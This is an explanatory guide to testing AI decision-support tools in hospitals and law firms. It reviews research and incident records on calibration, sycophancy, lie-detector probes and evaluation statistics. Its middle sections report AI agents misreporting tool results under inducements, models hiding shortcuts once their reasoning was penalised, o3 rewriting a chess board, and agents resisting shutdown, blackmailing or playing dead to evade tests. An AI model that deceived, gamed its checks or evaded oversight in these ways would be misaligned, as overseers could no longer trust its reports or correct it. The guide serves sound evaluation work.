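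Most experiments give the model a reason to lie. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) looked for deception when the prompt contained no such reason. They gave 16 models lists of invented people, stated who could contact whom, and asked whether one person could reach another through a chain of contacts. The right answer was "yes" when the chain was complete and "no" when a link was missing.

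They calculated two scores. The "deceptive intention" score measures whether a model does better on one kind of chain than on the other:

*ρ* = ½ ln(*R*₁ × *R*₂).

Here *R*₁ is the share of right answers on complete chains divided by the share on broken chains. *R*₂ is the same ratio after the researchers reverse the question, so that "yes" becomes "no". A model that is simply biased toward "yes" might get 90% of complete chains and 60% of broken ones right in the original wording, then 60% and 90% after the reversal. The ratios are then 1.5 and 0.67, their product is 1, and the score is 0. If the model gets 90% of complete chains and 60% of broken ones right in both wordings, the score is about 0.41.

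The "deceptive behaviour" score is the share of conversations in which the model gets the long question wrong but then correctly answers a simpler one that depends on the same fact. Wu and colleagues treat the simple answer as what the model believes and the long answer as what it chose to express. Both scores rose with difficulty for most models, and larger models did not always have lower scores.

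Wu and colleagues concede that neither the intention score nor the behaviour score can establish deception alone. A consistent mistake could produce a high intention score, and guessing on hard questions could produce a high behaviour score. They argue that high values of both are strong evidence of deception.

That inference is doubtful. A model that tends to overlook gaps in long chains would score high on both measures, because it would wrongly answer "yes" to long broken chains but notice the gap when asked about it directly. A clerk who can do each step of a long sum but loses a digit along the way has not lied about the total. It is also unclear how the model would gain from misleading anyone about whether two invented people can talk to each other, so the behaviour does not meet Chen's definition. Buyers can still learn from the experiment that a correct answer to a simple question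 does not guarantee a correct answer to a longer one on the same facts.

### The same task with and without an inducement

*DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test much closer to office work. It has 1,532 pairs of tasks across 28 professional scenarios, including clinical medicine and financial compliance. Both tasks in a pair contain the same facts, files and tools. The neutral version has only routine requirements, while the other adds an inducement, which could be pressure (such as a threat of replacement), a reward, a gap in supervision or a conflict between goals.

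An agent counts as deceptive if it misrepresents facts that the task has given it. For example, a tool reports that a file does not exist, and the agent says it has downloaded the file. The table shows how often nine models were deceptive in this sense when reporting on their tool use and during longer workflows.

| Model | Tool reports, neutral | Tool reports, induced | Long workflows, neutral | Long workflows, induced |
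|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.2% | 36.8% | 1.5% | 47.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4.5% | 45.5% | 5.5% | 84.7% |
| GLM 5.3-Flash | 4.9% | 27.1% | 33.1% | 94.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.0% | 54.8% | 3.1% | 99.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.1% | 66.6% | 54.7% | 97.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.3% | 36.0% | 58.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11.1% | 36.2% | 53.1% | 78.6% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 19.1% | 78.4% | 50.5% | 98.5% |
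| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 23.8% | 80.6% | 21.7% | 99.5% |

The inducements raised every model's deception rate. In long workflows, they moved Grok 4.5 from the second-lowest rate to the highest, so a buyer who had tested it only under neutral conditions would have badly misjudged it. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the lowest rate in long workflows with inducements, deceived in nearly half of them.

With inducements, the rate was 74.3% in medicine and the life sciences, 72.8% in law and public governance and 72.7% in finance and management. Each was more than 50 percentage points higher than in the neutral version. Software engineering had the lowest rate, 37.2%. Xu and colleagues think this may be because programmers can run code and see at once whether it works, while checking a medical or legal report can require reconstructing the evidence over many steps.

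Adding inducements sometimes reduced deception. When Xu and colleagues combined inducements in tool-use tasks for Claude Opus 5, deception fell from 58.7% with a reward alone to 19.3% with all four kinds, and open refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. The combined versions may have looked more obviously like manipulation. A hospital that tests a tool with a crude prompt such as "lie or we will shut you down" could therefore see little deception, then encounter it in use when a manager asks for "fewer open cases by Friday".

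The percentages apply to tasks in which an agent could misreport what happened by claiming success, and many real tasks go smoothly. If a record search fails in 2% of a hospital's cases and the agent hides 10% of those failures, doctors would receive a false report in 2 of every 1,000 cases. If the agent hides half the failures because somebody has added a reward for completed reports, the figure rises to 10 in 1,000.

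Another model, Claude Fable 5, judged which responses were deceptive. On a sample of 100, it agreed with the combined verdict of human reviewers 97% of the time. That is good enough to distinguish a 5% deception rate from a 50% one, but a measured rate as low as 1.5% could consist largely of the judge's mistakes. Most disagreements involved subtle omissions, to which the judge was more sensitive than people were.

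Some of what the judge counted may also be ordinary failure. In long workflows, an agent that loses track of a correction will report outdated facts even if nothing rewards it. This might explain part of the neutral rates of over 50%, but it cannot easily explain the rise in the induced versions, which had the same facts and corrections.

### The comparison with talking apes

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, compare research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers use "scheming" to mean covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people want. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and researchers took this as evidence that she could combine words creatively. They had not worked out how often apes would produce apt combinations by chance.

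The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim. He found that trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was a repetitive request for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after he published his results.

Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in research on AI. The CAPTCHA story is an anecdote that was exaggerated as people retold it. In a study of "sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming on a test), researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers on dangerous topics, and it did, as one would expect from a model that follows instructions. In a study of cheating at chess, the definition of a hack included unexpected moves, which might just have been bad moves. This did not undermine the whole result, because one of the models, o3, tried to rewrite the board in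 74% of games.

They also argue that a sinister story can make ordinary behaviour look alarming. If researchers tell a model to finish its task at all costs and also to shut itself down, it will sometimes do one and sometimes the other. A model told to recommend one dessert but also told that another is better may waver in the same way, but nobody would see that as a threat.

Their last complaint is that words such as "pretends" and "willing" imply beliefs and desires. A language model can play many roles, just as an actor can play a gangster on stage without behaving like one at home. So a fictional scenario in which a model commits blackmail may be a poor guide to how it will behave elsewhere.

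One answer from researchers who worry about deception is that waiting for rigorous evidence is dangerous if the harm could be catastrophic. Summerfield and colleagues reply that the importance of a risk should not change how anyone assesses the evidence for it. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reconcile the two views better by arguing that uncertain evidence can justify precautions as long as nobody describes it as settled.

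Gupta and colleagues distinguish between claims a study might support about what a model does, how its behavior affects people, and what causes that behavior. Evidence that a model produces misleading reports is enough to justify monitoring it, and evidence that those reports mislead doctors strengthens the case for restricting its use. Showing that the model pursues a hidden goal requires experiments that change the suspected cause and rule out simpler explanations.

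Judges can agree closely even when a test's scenarios are flawed. DeceptionBench, an older test, reported that its automated judge agreed with people 97.1% of the time, but Gupta and colleagues found that 18% of its scenarios lacked the facts needed to decide whether an answer was deceptive. DecepEval's 97% agreement therefore shows that the model and the reviewers applied the rules similarly, not that the tasks were sound.

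*Scheming in the wild* (2026) accepts that many laboratory experiments on AI deception are unrealistic and lack hypotheses, and proposes monitoring real incidents instead. It still concludes that the experiments point to concerning behaviour.

DecepEval answers part of the criticism by counting how often the behaviour occurs and comparing matched versions of each task. The objection about following instructions still partly applies. In one example, an agent has to assess a claim, but its department wants to keep the original conclusion without reopening the review. An agent that conceals contrary evidence is, to some extent, doing what the department asked. The report misleads the person relying on it either way, but the cause matters for the remedy, because an organisation can withdraw a bad instruction more easily than it can change a model's training.

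### Testing whether the reader's knowledge matters

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, accepts that misleading output can do harm whatever produces it, but asks what evidence would show that a system misleads because misleading works. He imagines a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, the program will trade and then deny having done so. A researcher who looked only at those runs might call the program a liar, although nothing in the program connects the denial with any advantage.

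Real models can produce a milder version of this. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so they sometimes output a false answer even though they gave the true one a higher probability. Shkolnikov gave two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, a factual record and asked a yes-or-no question about it. In most cases the usual settings ruled out the false answer. In the remaining cases, about one answer in five was false, even when the model had given the true answer a higher probability.

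He also questions using a later answer as evidence of an earlier belief, as in the study of contact chains. He told the models to secretly choose one of ten options and say only "DONE". When he then asked which they had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten options, because no choice existed until he asked. When he gave a model a secret choice at the start, it reported that choice almost every time.

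In his most useful experiment, a fictional trading assistant received a tip about a merger before it was public, traded on it, and then had to tell a manager whether it had received such information. The manager already knew about the tip in one version and did not in the other. Gemma's preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher when the manager did not know, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. The manager's knowledge should have made no difference if the models were only making random errors or repeating a familiar story.

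This is better evidence of deception than any transcript, because the models favoured concealment more when it could change what someone believed. But the effect fell from 59 points to 8 for Gemma, and from 25 to 1 for Qwen, when the questions were worded negatively rather than positively. The evidence also comes from only two fairly small models in one invented story.

Shkolnikov then asked where the strategy came from. The models were told to protect the profits and that an honest report would forfeit them. Also telling them to keep quiet about the source raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. He concludes that no existing experiment shows a model deceiving in pursuit of a goal of its own. Whether or not he is right, a hospital should take seriously how much a few words in the instructions can change what a tool conceals.

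### Which results apply to a decision-support tool

The game results are relevant to a tool if, as in the games, its reward depends on people's reactions and it has information they lack. A statistical predictor trained only to match recorded outcomes can be badly wrong, but its training does not reward it for convincing a doctor. Deception becomes a concern if the vendor later tunes the predictor on user ratings, sales or queue length.

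Staged tests involving blackmail or resistance to shutdown have little relevance to a chatbot that summarises a scan, but more to an agent that can read staff emails and act on them without approval. A hospital that gives an agent that much access should treat those tests as a reason to limit what the agent can do, even though nobody knows how often the behaviour would occur in practice.

DecepEval is the most directly relevant to a hospital or law firm, because people who rely on an agent often know only what it reports about its own work. A hospital can automatically log every record search and compare the log with the agent's report. If the log shows a failed search but the report gives a normal result, staff have found the problem without deciding whether the agent deceived anyone. They should run the comparison on routine work, then repeat it with the targets and deadlines that real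 managers would add.

All 50 benchmarks that Shi and colleagues examined test for false statements, but only 18% test for omissions. Just three touch on true statements that mislead through emphasis or framing, and none focuses on them. A summary that says "blood pressure normal, patient comfortable" may be accurate but fail to mention that the patient takes a blood thinner. A tool could pass nearly every published test of deception and still produce that summary daily. To check for omissions, doctors can list the necessary facts before reading a summary, then count how many it leaves out.

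The experiment with Amy suggests a way to tell whether such omissions are innocent. Staff can give the tool the same record twice, saying once that the doctor has read it and once that the doctor has not. A good summary might reasonably leave out more when the doctor already knows the facts. If the tool instead leaves out a failed test or an awkward result more often when the doctor would not otherwise know about it, the hospital should not rely on its summaries and should ask the vendor what the tuning rewarded.

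## Checking what the system says about its own answers

A doctor reading the tablet's result during a shift has no log or answer key to compare it with. The screen typically shows an answer, a confidence figure such as "90%" and a one-sentence explanation. Both the confidence figure and the explanation can be misleading even when the answer is right, so each needs its own check.

### Counting right answers at each level of confidence

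To measure calibration, staff group past answers by stated confidence and count how many in each group were right. The hospital could do this for 200 results that senior doctors have judged blind.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 78 | 78% |
| 70% | 60 | 41 | 68% |
| 50% | 40 | 21 | 53% |

A perfectly calibrated tool would usually get between 84 and 95 of the 100 answers in the top group right. This tool got 78, which is too few to attribute to chance. If nurses skip the second look whenever the tablet shows 90%, they will let through 22 errors in every 100 such results instead of the 10 they expected. The average for all 200 answers understates this problem. The tool's mean confidence was 76% and it was right 70% of the time, a gap of 6 points compared with 12 in the top group.

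Researchers often summarise calibration and accuracy together in the Brier score, the average of

(*p* − *y*)²,

where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. At 90% confidence, a right answer adds 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81, so 90 right answers out of 100 give a score of 0.09 and 78 give 0.186. Somebody who picks blindly among four options and honestly states 25% scores 0.1875, almost the same. Stating the true probability always gives the best expected score, so bluffing doesn't pay.

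ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models from 2025 and early 2026 a set of 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with scores of 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than honest blind guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 although it was one of Google's newer models. The volunteer answered only 70.5% of the questions correctly, against 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and nearly matched its score by being less sure when wrong. One volunteer can't represent people in general, however, and some of the questions were deliberately unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

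Some models can be overconfident when they answer questions about documents. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked six models 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents, three times each. When the folder held only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave every answer a confidence of at least 90%. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% of its answers counted as right. Claude Fable 5's most confident answers had an average confidence of 94.5%, and 94.8% of them were right. After Sánchez added irrelevant documents, the share that were right fell to 88.9%, while the model's confidence barely changed.

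The grading program sometimes rejected a right answer because of its format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million", so GPT-5.6 Sol's real gap is probably smaller than the measured one.

A calibration record from one task is also weak evidence about calibration on another. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematical conjectures that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. On the 87 that proved suitable, its average estimate was 61.7%, and it settled nine, or 10.3%. Part of that gap may come from selection, because choosing problems with high estimates favours those where the model overestimated its chances. The model also made these estimates before starting, which is different from rating a finished answer.

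The estimates were still useful for ranking. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or higher (24%) and 5 of the other 70 (7%). A hospital can also use badly calibrated confidence scores to rank results and check those with the lowest scores first. It can also relabel the scores, so nurses see 78% where the tool produced 90%, as long as it repeats the count after every update. Neither method works if the tool gives every result a score of 98%.

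### Stated reasons and actual causes

An explanation is unfaithful when the reason it gives is not what produced the answer. Researchers usually cannot tell what produced an answer, so they introduce a cause themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint almost certainly caused the change, and the researchers check whether the explanation mentions the hint.

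*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 attributed suggested answers to authority figures or arranged the answers to example questions in a pattern. The models followed these cues and gave explanations that never mentioned them. In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* tested models trained to write out their reasoning before answering. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

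Young repeated the experiment on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training predicted its rate better than its size did. Three methods of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so the exact figures depend on the method used.

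These rates cover the reasoning text, which users of a finished product may never see. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked". The table covers 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong option that the hint suggested.

| Where the hint's keywords appeared | Share of cases |
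|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the best rate in the first study, mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer in 92.5% of its cases. None of the 819 answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B contained a keyword. The keyword search is crude, because some keywords are ordinary words, such as "source" and "pattern", that are likely to appear by chance in thousands of words of reasoning, and a short answer has less room to mention anything. Even so, a buyer should ask whether staff will see the reasoning or only a summary of it.

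The hospital can check explanations by changing the facts they cite. Suppose the tablet shows "can wait" and cites the patient's young age and lack of chest pain as the reasons. Staff can raise the age to 80 and add chest pain, first separately and then together, because either reason might be enough alone. If the result stays the same when both change, the explanation is probably unfaithful. Staff can then change facts the explanation left out, such as the length of the queue. If one of those changes the result, they have found an influence that doctors couldn't see on the screen.

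US lenders must give refused applicants specific reasons for the decision. A lender that copies those reasons from a language model's explanation may give reasons that had nothing to do with the decision.

### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Google accidentally did something like training a model not to write about cheating. In a post of 13 October, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of getting a high score without doing the task properly.

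*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If there were 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, the number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who judged progress by how often the model wrote about shortcuts would have thought the problem was shrinking.

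This was one small run, and no released model came out of it. In a comparable Google run where the penalty could no longer depend on the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A hospital should ask its vendor whether training rewarded or penalised the reasoning text, and should be wary of a tool whose vendor tuned its explanations based on how reassuring doctors found them.

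### Agreement with the user

Training that rewards the answers human raters prefer can make a system sycophantic. Suppose a user believes that antibiotics cure colds, and 100 raters compare an answer that agrees with one that politely corrects the mistake. If 55 of them prefer the answer that agrees, training rewards agreement. The effect should be strongest on questions whose answers the raters cannot check.

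Young tested for this directly with a hint that a professor favours a particular wrong option. The 12 models chose that option 2,037 times in roughly 6,000 attempts, or about a third of the time. Some of those would have been mistakes anyway, but probably not many, because a hint in the form of a visual pattern led to only 186 such answers in about as many attempts. The models were fairly open about following the professor. In 58.8% of the cases where they did so, both the reasoning and the answer contained one of the keywords. This acknowledgement helps a reader who notices it, but the answer is still wrong.

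*Certainty robustness* (2026) challenged four models on answers they had just given. Gemini 3 Pro was stable, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was extremely susceptible to flat contradiction. Yet Claude had generally reported more confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones, and it scored close to GPT-5.2 on that measure. A model can therefore give useful confidence figures and still abandon a right answer when a user objects.

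To test for sycophancy, the hospital can run the same cases with and without the user's own view. The results below are invented.

| What the nurse adds to the case | "Doctor now" for 100 urgent patients | "Doctor now" for 100 patients who can wait |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 10 |
| "I think this patient needs a doctor" | 97 | 24 |
| "I think this patient can wait" | 71 | 4 |

The nurse's opinion changes the tool's result whether or not the opinion is right. Some change is reasonable, because a nurse who has seen the patient may know something that isn't on the tablet, but it makes the tool a poor second opinion. Suppose nurses working alone miss 10 of every 100 urgent patients. If the tool isn't given the nurse's opinion and its mistakes are independent of the nurses' mistakes, it will miss one of those 10. But when the nurse has entered "can wait", the tool misses 29% of urgent patients,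 so it will miss about three of the 10. The simplest remedy is to get the tool's result before anyone enters an opinion.

Staff should also test how the tool responds to objections by typing "I don't think that's right" after both correct and incorrect results. A useful tool changes its wrong answers much more often than its right ones. If a tool changes both equally often, it is responding only to the objection.

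### What lie detectors can and cannot do

Most automated lie detectors for language models are probes. A language model computes many numbers as it processes text, and a probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to those numbers using examples of true and false statements. The probe then scores how likely each new answer is to be honest.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on three models. They told the models to play characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 true and false answers. They measured how often a probe ranked a true answer above a false one, so random scoring would give 0.5. On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the earlier probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94.

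Those scores were misleading. Every false answer followed an instruction to play a character and no true answer did, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instruction. When the researchers placed the true and false answers after the same instruction, one probe's score fell from 0.90 to 0.33, which is worse than random.

In a further test, the instructions required an answer in square brackets, but the wrong answer was in square brackets and the right one was in round brackets. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4, so they had apparently learned to detect whether an answer followed the instructions rather than whether it was true. The exception scored 0.96 on this test but did badly elsewhere.

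von Klinski and colleagues built a new probe whose training examples included false answers that followed instructions. It scored about 0.98 with the characters, whether or not the instructions differed, and 1.0 on the bracket test. The perfect score is unsurprising, since they designed the training to remove that weakness, but the result with the characters is a real improvement. They still expect other misleading patterns to turn up. Their tests used single short answers and models of at most 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.

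Even a perfect probe of this kind would miss ordinary mistakes. The researchers defined a lie as an answer that contradicts the one the model consistently gives when it has no reason to mislead, and they discarded questions the model got wrong in that condition. Under this definition, if a model consistently gives the wrong dose of a drug, that answer counts as honest.

The base rate matters here too. Suppose 5 answers in 1,000 are lies, and a detector flags 95% of lies and 5% of honest answers. It will flag about 55 answers, of which about 5 are lies. The detector might be good enough for choosing which answers to investigate, but not for accusing a tool of deception or clearing it.

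A hospital that uses a model over the internet usually has no access to its internal numbers, so it cannot run a probe at all. Cai, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *DECOR*, offer a method that needs only the text. One language model splits the source material into single facts and gives each a weight *w* from 1 to 3 (decisive). Another scores how far the answer omits, distorts, avoids or obscures each fact, from 0 to 1. The average of those four scores is *m*, and the overall index is

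sum of (*w* × *m*) / sum of *w*.

The method outperformed five other text-only detectors, but the averaging can hide a serious omission. For example, a summary might correctly report that the patient has normal blood pressure and is comfortable, each with a weight of 1, but leave out a blood thinner with a weight of 3. If the omission scores 1 and everything else scores 0, *m* is 0.25 for the blood thinner, and the index is (3 × 0.25)/5 = 0.15 on a scale that goes up to 1. Doctors should therefore read the scores for the decisive facts and ignore the index. The method also can't find facts missing from the source material.

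### What 300 trials without a failure can rule out

Suppose the hospital tests the tablet on 300 urgent patients and it flags every one. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.01.

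A good approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot distinguish zero from 1%.

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Possible failures in 100,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 9,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

Sánchez ran into the same limit when checking the grading program. A blind review of 25 answers that the program had passed found no mistakes, but under a slightly more cautious formula, the error rate could still have been as high as about 13%.

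The calculation also assumes that each trial is a different patient and that these patients resemble the ones the tablet will be used for. If the system can distinguish a test from real use, as could the simulated agents that played dead, no number of successful trials is enough. A hospital that cannot tolerate 1,000 failures needs either far more trials or a way to check individual answers.

### Evidence that someone else can check

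Some answers can come with evidence that a person can check without trusting the system, most simply a source that the reader can open. Sánchez distinguishes a citation, which a model can invent, from a "receipt", a pointer to a specific passage that somebody else can verify. The difference came up when Claude Fable 5, which was helping Sánchez write the paper, produced accurate tables of results along with three false statements about how the study worked, all in the same confident tone. Checking the tables would not have exposed the false statements, so each claim needs its own receipt.

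A lawyer should therefore open the cited case, find the passage and decide whether it supports the claim. It also helps to read the surrounding sentences, since an accurate quotation can leave out an exception in the next sentence.

Calculations are easier to check because staff can rerun them. If a tool recommends 15.4 mg of a drug at 0.1 mg per kilogram, a pharmacist can confirm that the formula gives 15.4 for a weight of 154. But if somebody entered the patient's weight in pounds, the right dose is 7 mg, and rerunning the calculation will reproduce the error. The pharmacist also has to check the inputs against the patient.

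Computer-checked proofs are the strongest evidence of the three. Khaitan and colleagues had all nine of the successful results written in Lean, a language in which a small program verifies every step of a proof. The model's greatly inflated confidence does not matter here, because nobody has to rely on it. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. The model also answered two other questions correctly as written, but only because the wording had left out a condition. In one, setting a quantity to zero made an equation impose no restriction. Some of the nine proofs also assume certain geometric facts, because Lean's library does not yet cover them. Similarly, a proof that a medical pump's software never exceeds the maximum dose does not help a patient if somebody set that maximum too high.

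No one can prove that a patient with a headache can safely wait, but a triage tablet can list the facts behind its result and link each one to where the patient or a nurse entered it. If a nurse taps "takes no blood thinners" and finds that nobody asked the patient about them, the nurse knows to ask.

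## Learning from recorded failures

A hospital can only test for failures that its staff think of. Records of what went wrong elsewhere can suggest others, and three public collections are good places to start.

### Where to look

The AI Incident Database collects press reports, court filings and other public documents about harm involving AI. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played an important part. A system does not meet that standard if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. A weakness that has not yet hurt anyone is called an "issue". The editors do not rule on whether allegations are true, so readers have to judge the attached reports themselves.

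The hospital can search for the vendor and the product first, then for "triage", "symptom checker" and "emergency department". It should check whether a search counts reports or incidents, because several reports can describe the same incident. Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail* describes a demonstration in which a search for "facial recognition" returned 89 reports, which may cover fewer than 89 incidents.

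The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically finds AI incidents in the news. Its data supplier processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Users can filter the results by country, sector, severity and type of harm. But AI sorts the news and writes summaries, and not every entry describes a malfunction. For example, the entry *Chinese AI Firms Expose U.S. Military Movements During Iran Conflict* is about companies whose software worked as they intended.

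Lawyers have a more specialised list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, in which the French lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin records court decisions about material that AI made up. It normally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party relied on such material.

For each relevant entry, staff should write down what went into the system, what came out, what people did with it, who was harmed and how the error came to light. They can then ask where their own procedures would have stopped the error. Entries often lack some of this information. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 750 incidents and describes persistent uncertainty about their causes, extent and severity.

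### Why the counts are not rates

Air travel deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database. Calculating that rate requires a count of the miles flown. Nobody has a comparable count of how often people use AI for triage or legal research, so the number of recorded failures cannot show how likely the next use is to fail.

Suppose lawyers file 100,000 AI-assisted documents one year and courts find invented material in 700 of them. The next year, lawyers file a million and courts find invented material in 2,100. The list of cases has tripled in length, but the rate has fallen from 7 in 1,000 to about 2 in 1,000. With different numbers of filings, the rate could have risen even though the two counts were the same.

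Incident counts also depend on the rules for inclusion. Atherton and McGregor would usually leave out a chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relied on, and a robot that detected its own abnormal movement and shut down. If every hospital installed a better safeguard, the number of incidents could fall without the software making fewer mistakes. The OECD's figures depend on what journalists choose to cover. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* therefore tracks changes in each theme's share of coverage, which reflects media attention as much as harm.

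The lists are much better at showing how failures happen. The five cases below range from a simple formula to a military targeting system.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme called Robodebt to look for benefit overpayments. It applied a fixed rule and was not AI. The system compared the earnings people had reported each fortnight with the yearly income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two did not match and the person did not supply further details, it divided the yearly income by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

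In a simplified example, a person earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, and claims benefit only when out of work. The full benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

| | Each of 13 fortnights in work | Each of 13 fortnights on benefit | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$26,000 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$26,000 |
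| Benefit received | A$0 | A$550 | A$7,150 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | A$0 | A$550 | A$7,150 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | Not claimed | A$100 | A$1,300 |
| Debt according to the system | A$0 | A$450 | A$5,850 |

This person reported everything correctly and owes nothing, but receives a demand for A$5,850. The yearly total is right, so checking it again would not reveal the mistake. Someone who really earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hid it while on benefit would have the same yearly income and reported earnings. The data cannot distinguish the honest claimant from the dishonest one because it does not record when the money was earned.

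Government staff had previously investigated such mismatches and could ask employers for payroll records. Under Robodebt, much of that work fell to the claimants, who had to find payslips that were sometimes years old. According to the Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021, the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission, which reported in 2023, heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

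Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful, but the government did not concede the point in court until November 2019. It then refunded the money. Checking a few dozen cases against real payslips would have exposed the error before the first letter went out.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model to give applications for childcare benefit a risk score. One of the inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials were not told why an application had scored highly, so they had to investigate without a reason they could test.

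A model like this can also learn from its own earlier choices. Suppose 5% of applications contain a mistake, whatever the applicant's nationality. If officials check 400 of 1,000 applications from foreigners and 100 of 1,000 from Dutch citizens, they will find about 20 mistakes in the first group and 5 in the second. A model trained on the number of mistakes found will rate foreigners as four times as risky and select even more of their applications for checking.

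The risk score ruined families only in combination with how officials enforced the rules. Officials treated small errors, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the childcare bill, as grounds for reclaiming a whole year's benefit. Many families suddenly owed tens of thousands of euros, and those whom the authority labelled fraudsters could not get an ordinary repayment plan. The highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until 2019. Officials also stopped the benefits of whole groups of parents because they suspected a childcare agency, and they did not need a risk score to do this.

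In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the parents' treatment an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, and the state began paying affected parents at least €30,000 each. A more accurate model would have spared some families an investigation, but parents who made small mistakes would still have been punished.

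### Invented cases in court

In October 2024, a federal court in California ruled on a filing in *Mortazavi v. Booz Allen Hamilton*. The plaintiff's lawyer had asked a generative AI tool to draft a motion to send the case back to state court. The draft included a made-up precedent and false quotations, and the lawyer admitted filing it without checking the citations. Charlotin records a $2,500 penalty and an order to disclose the matter to the State Bar of California. The harm here was mostly wasted time for the court and the other side, but in another case the client could lose a good argument that was filed alongside an invented one.

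The list of such decisions had about 712 entries at the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026, it had 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill.

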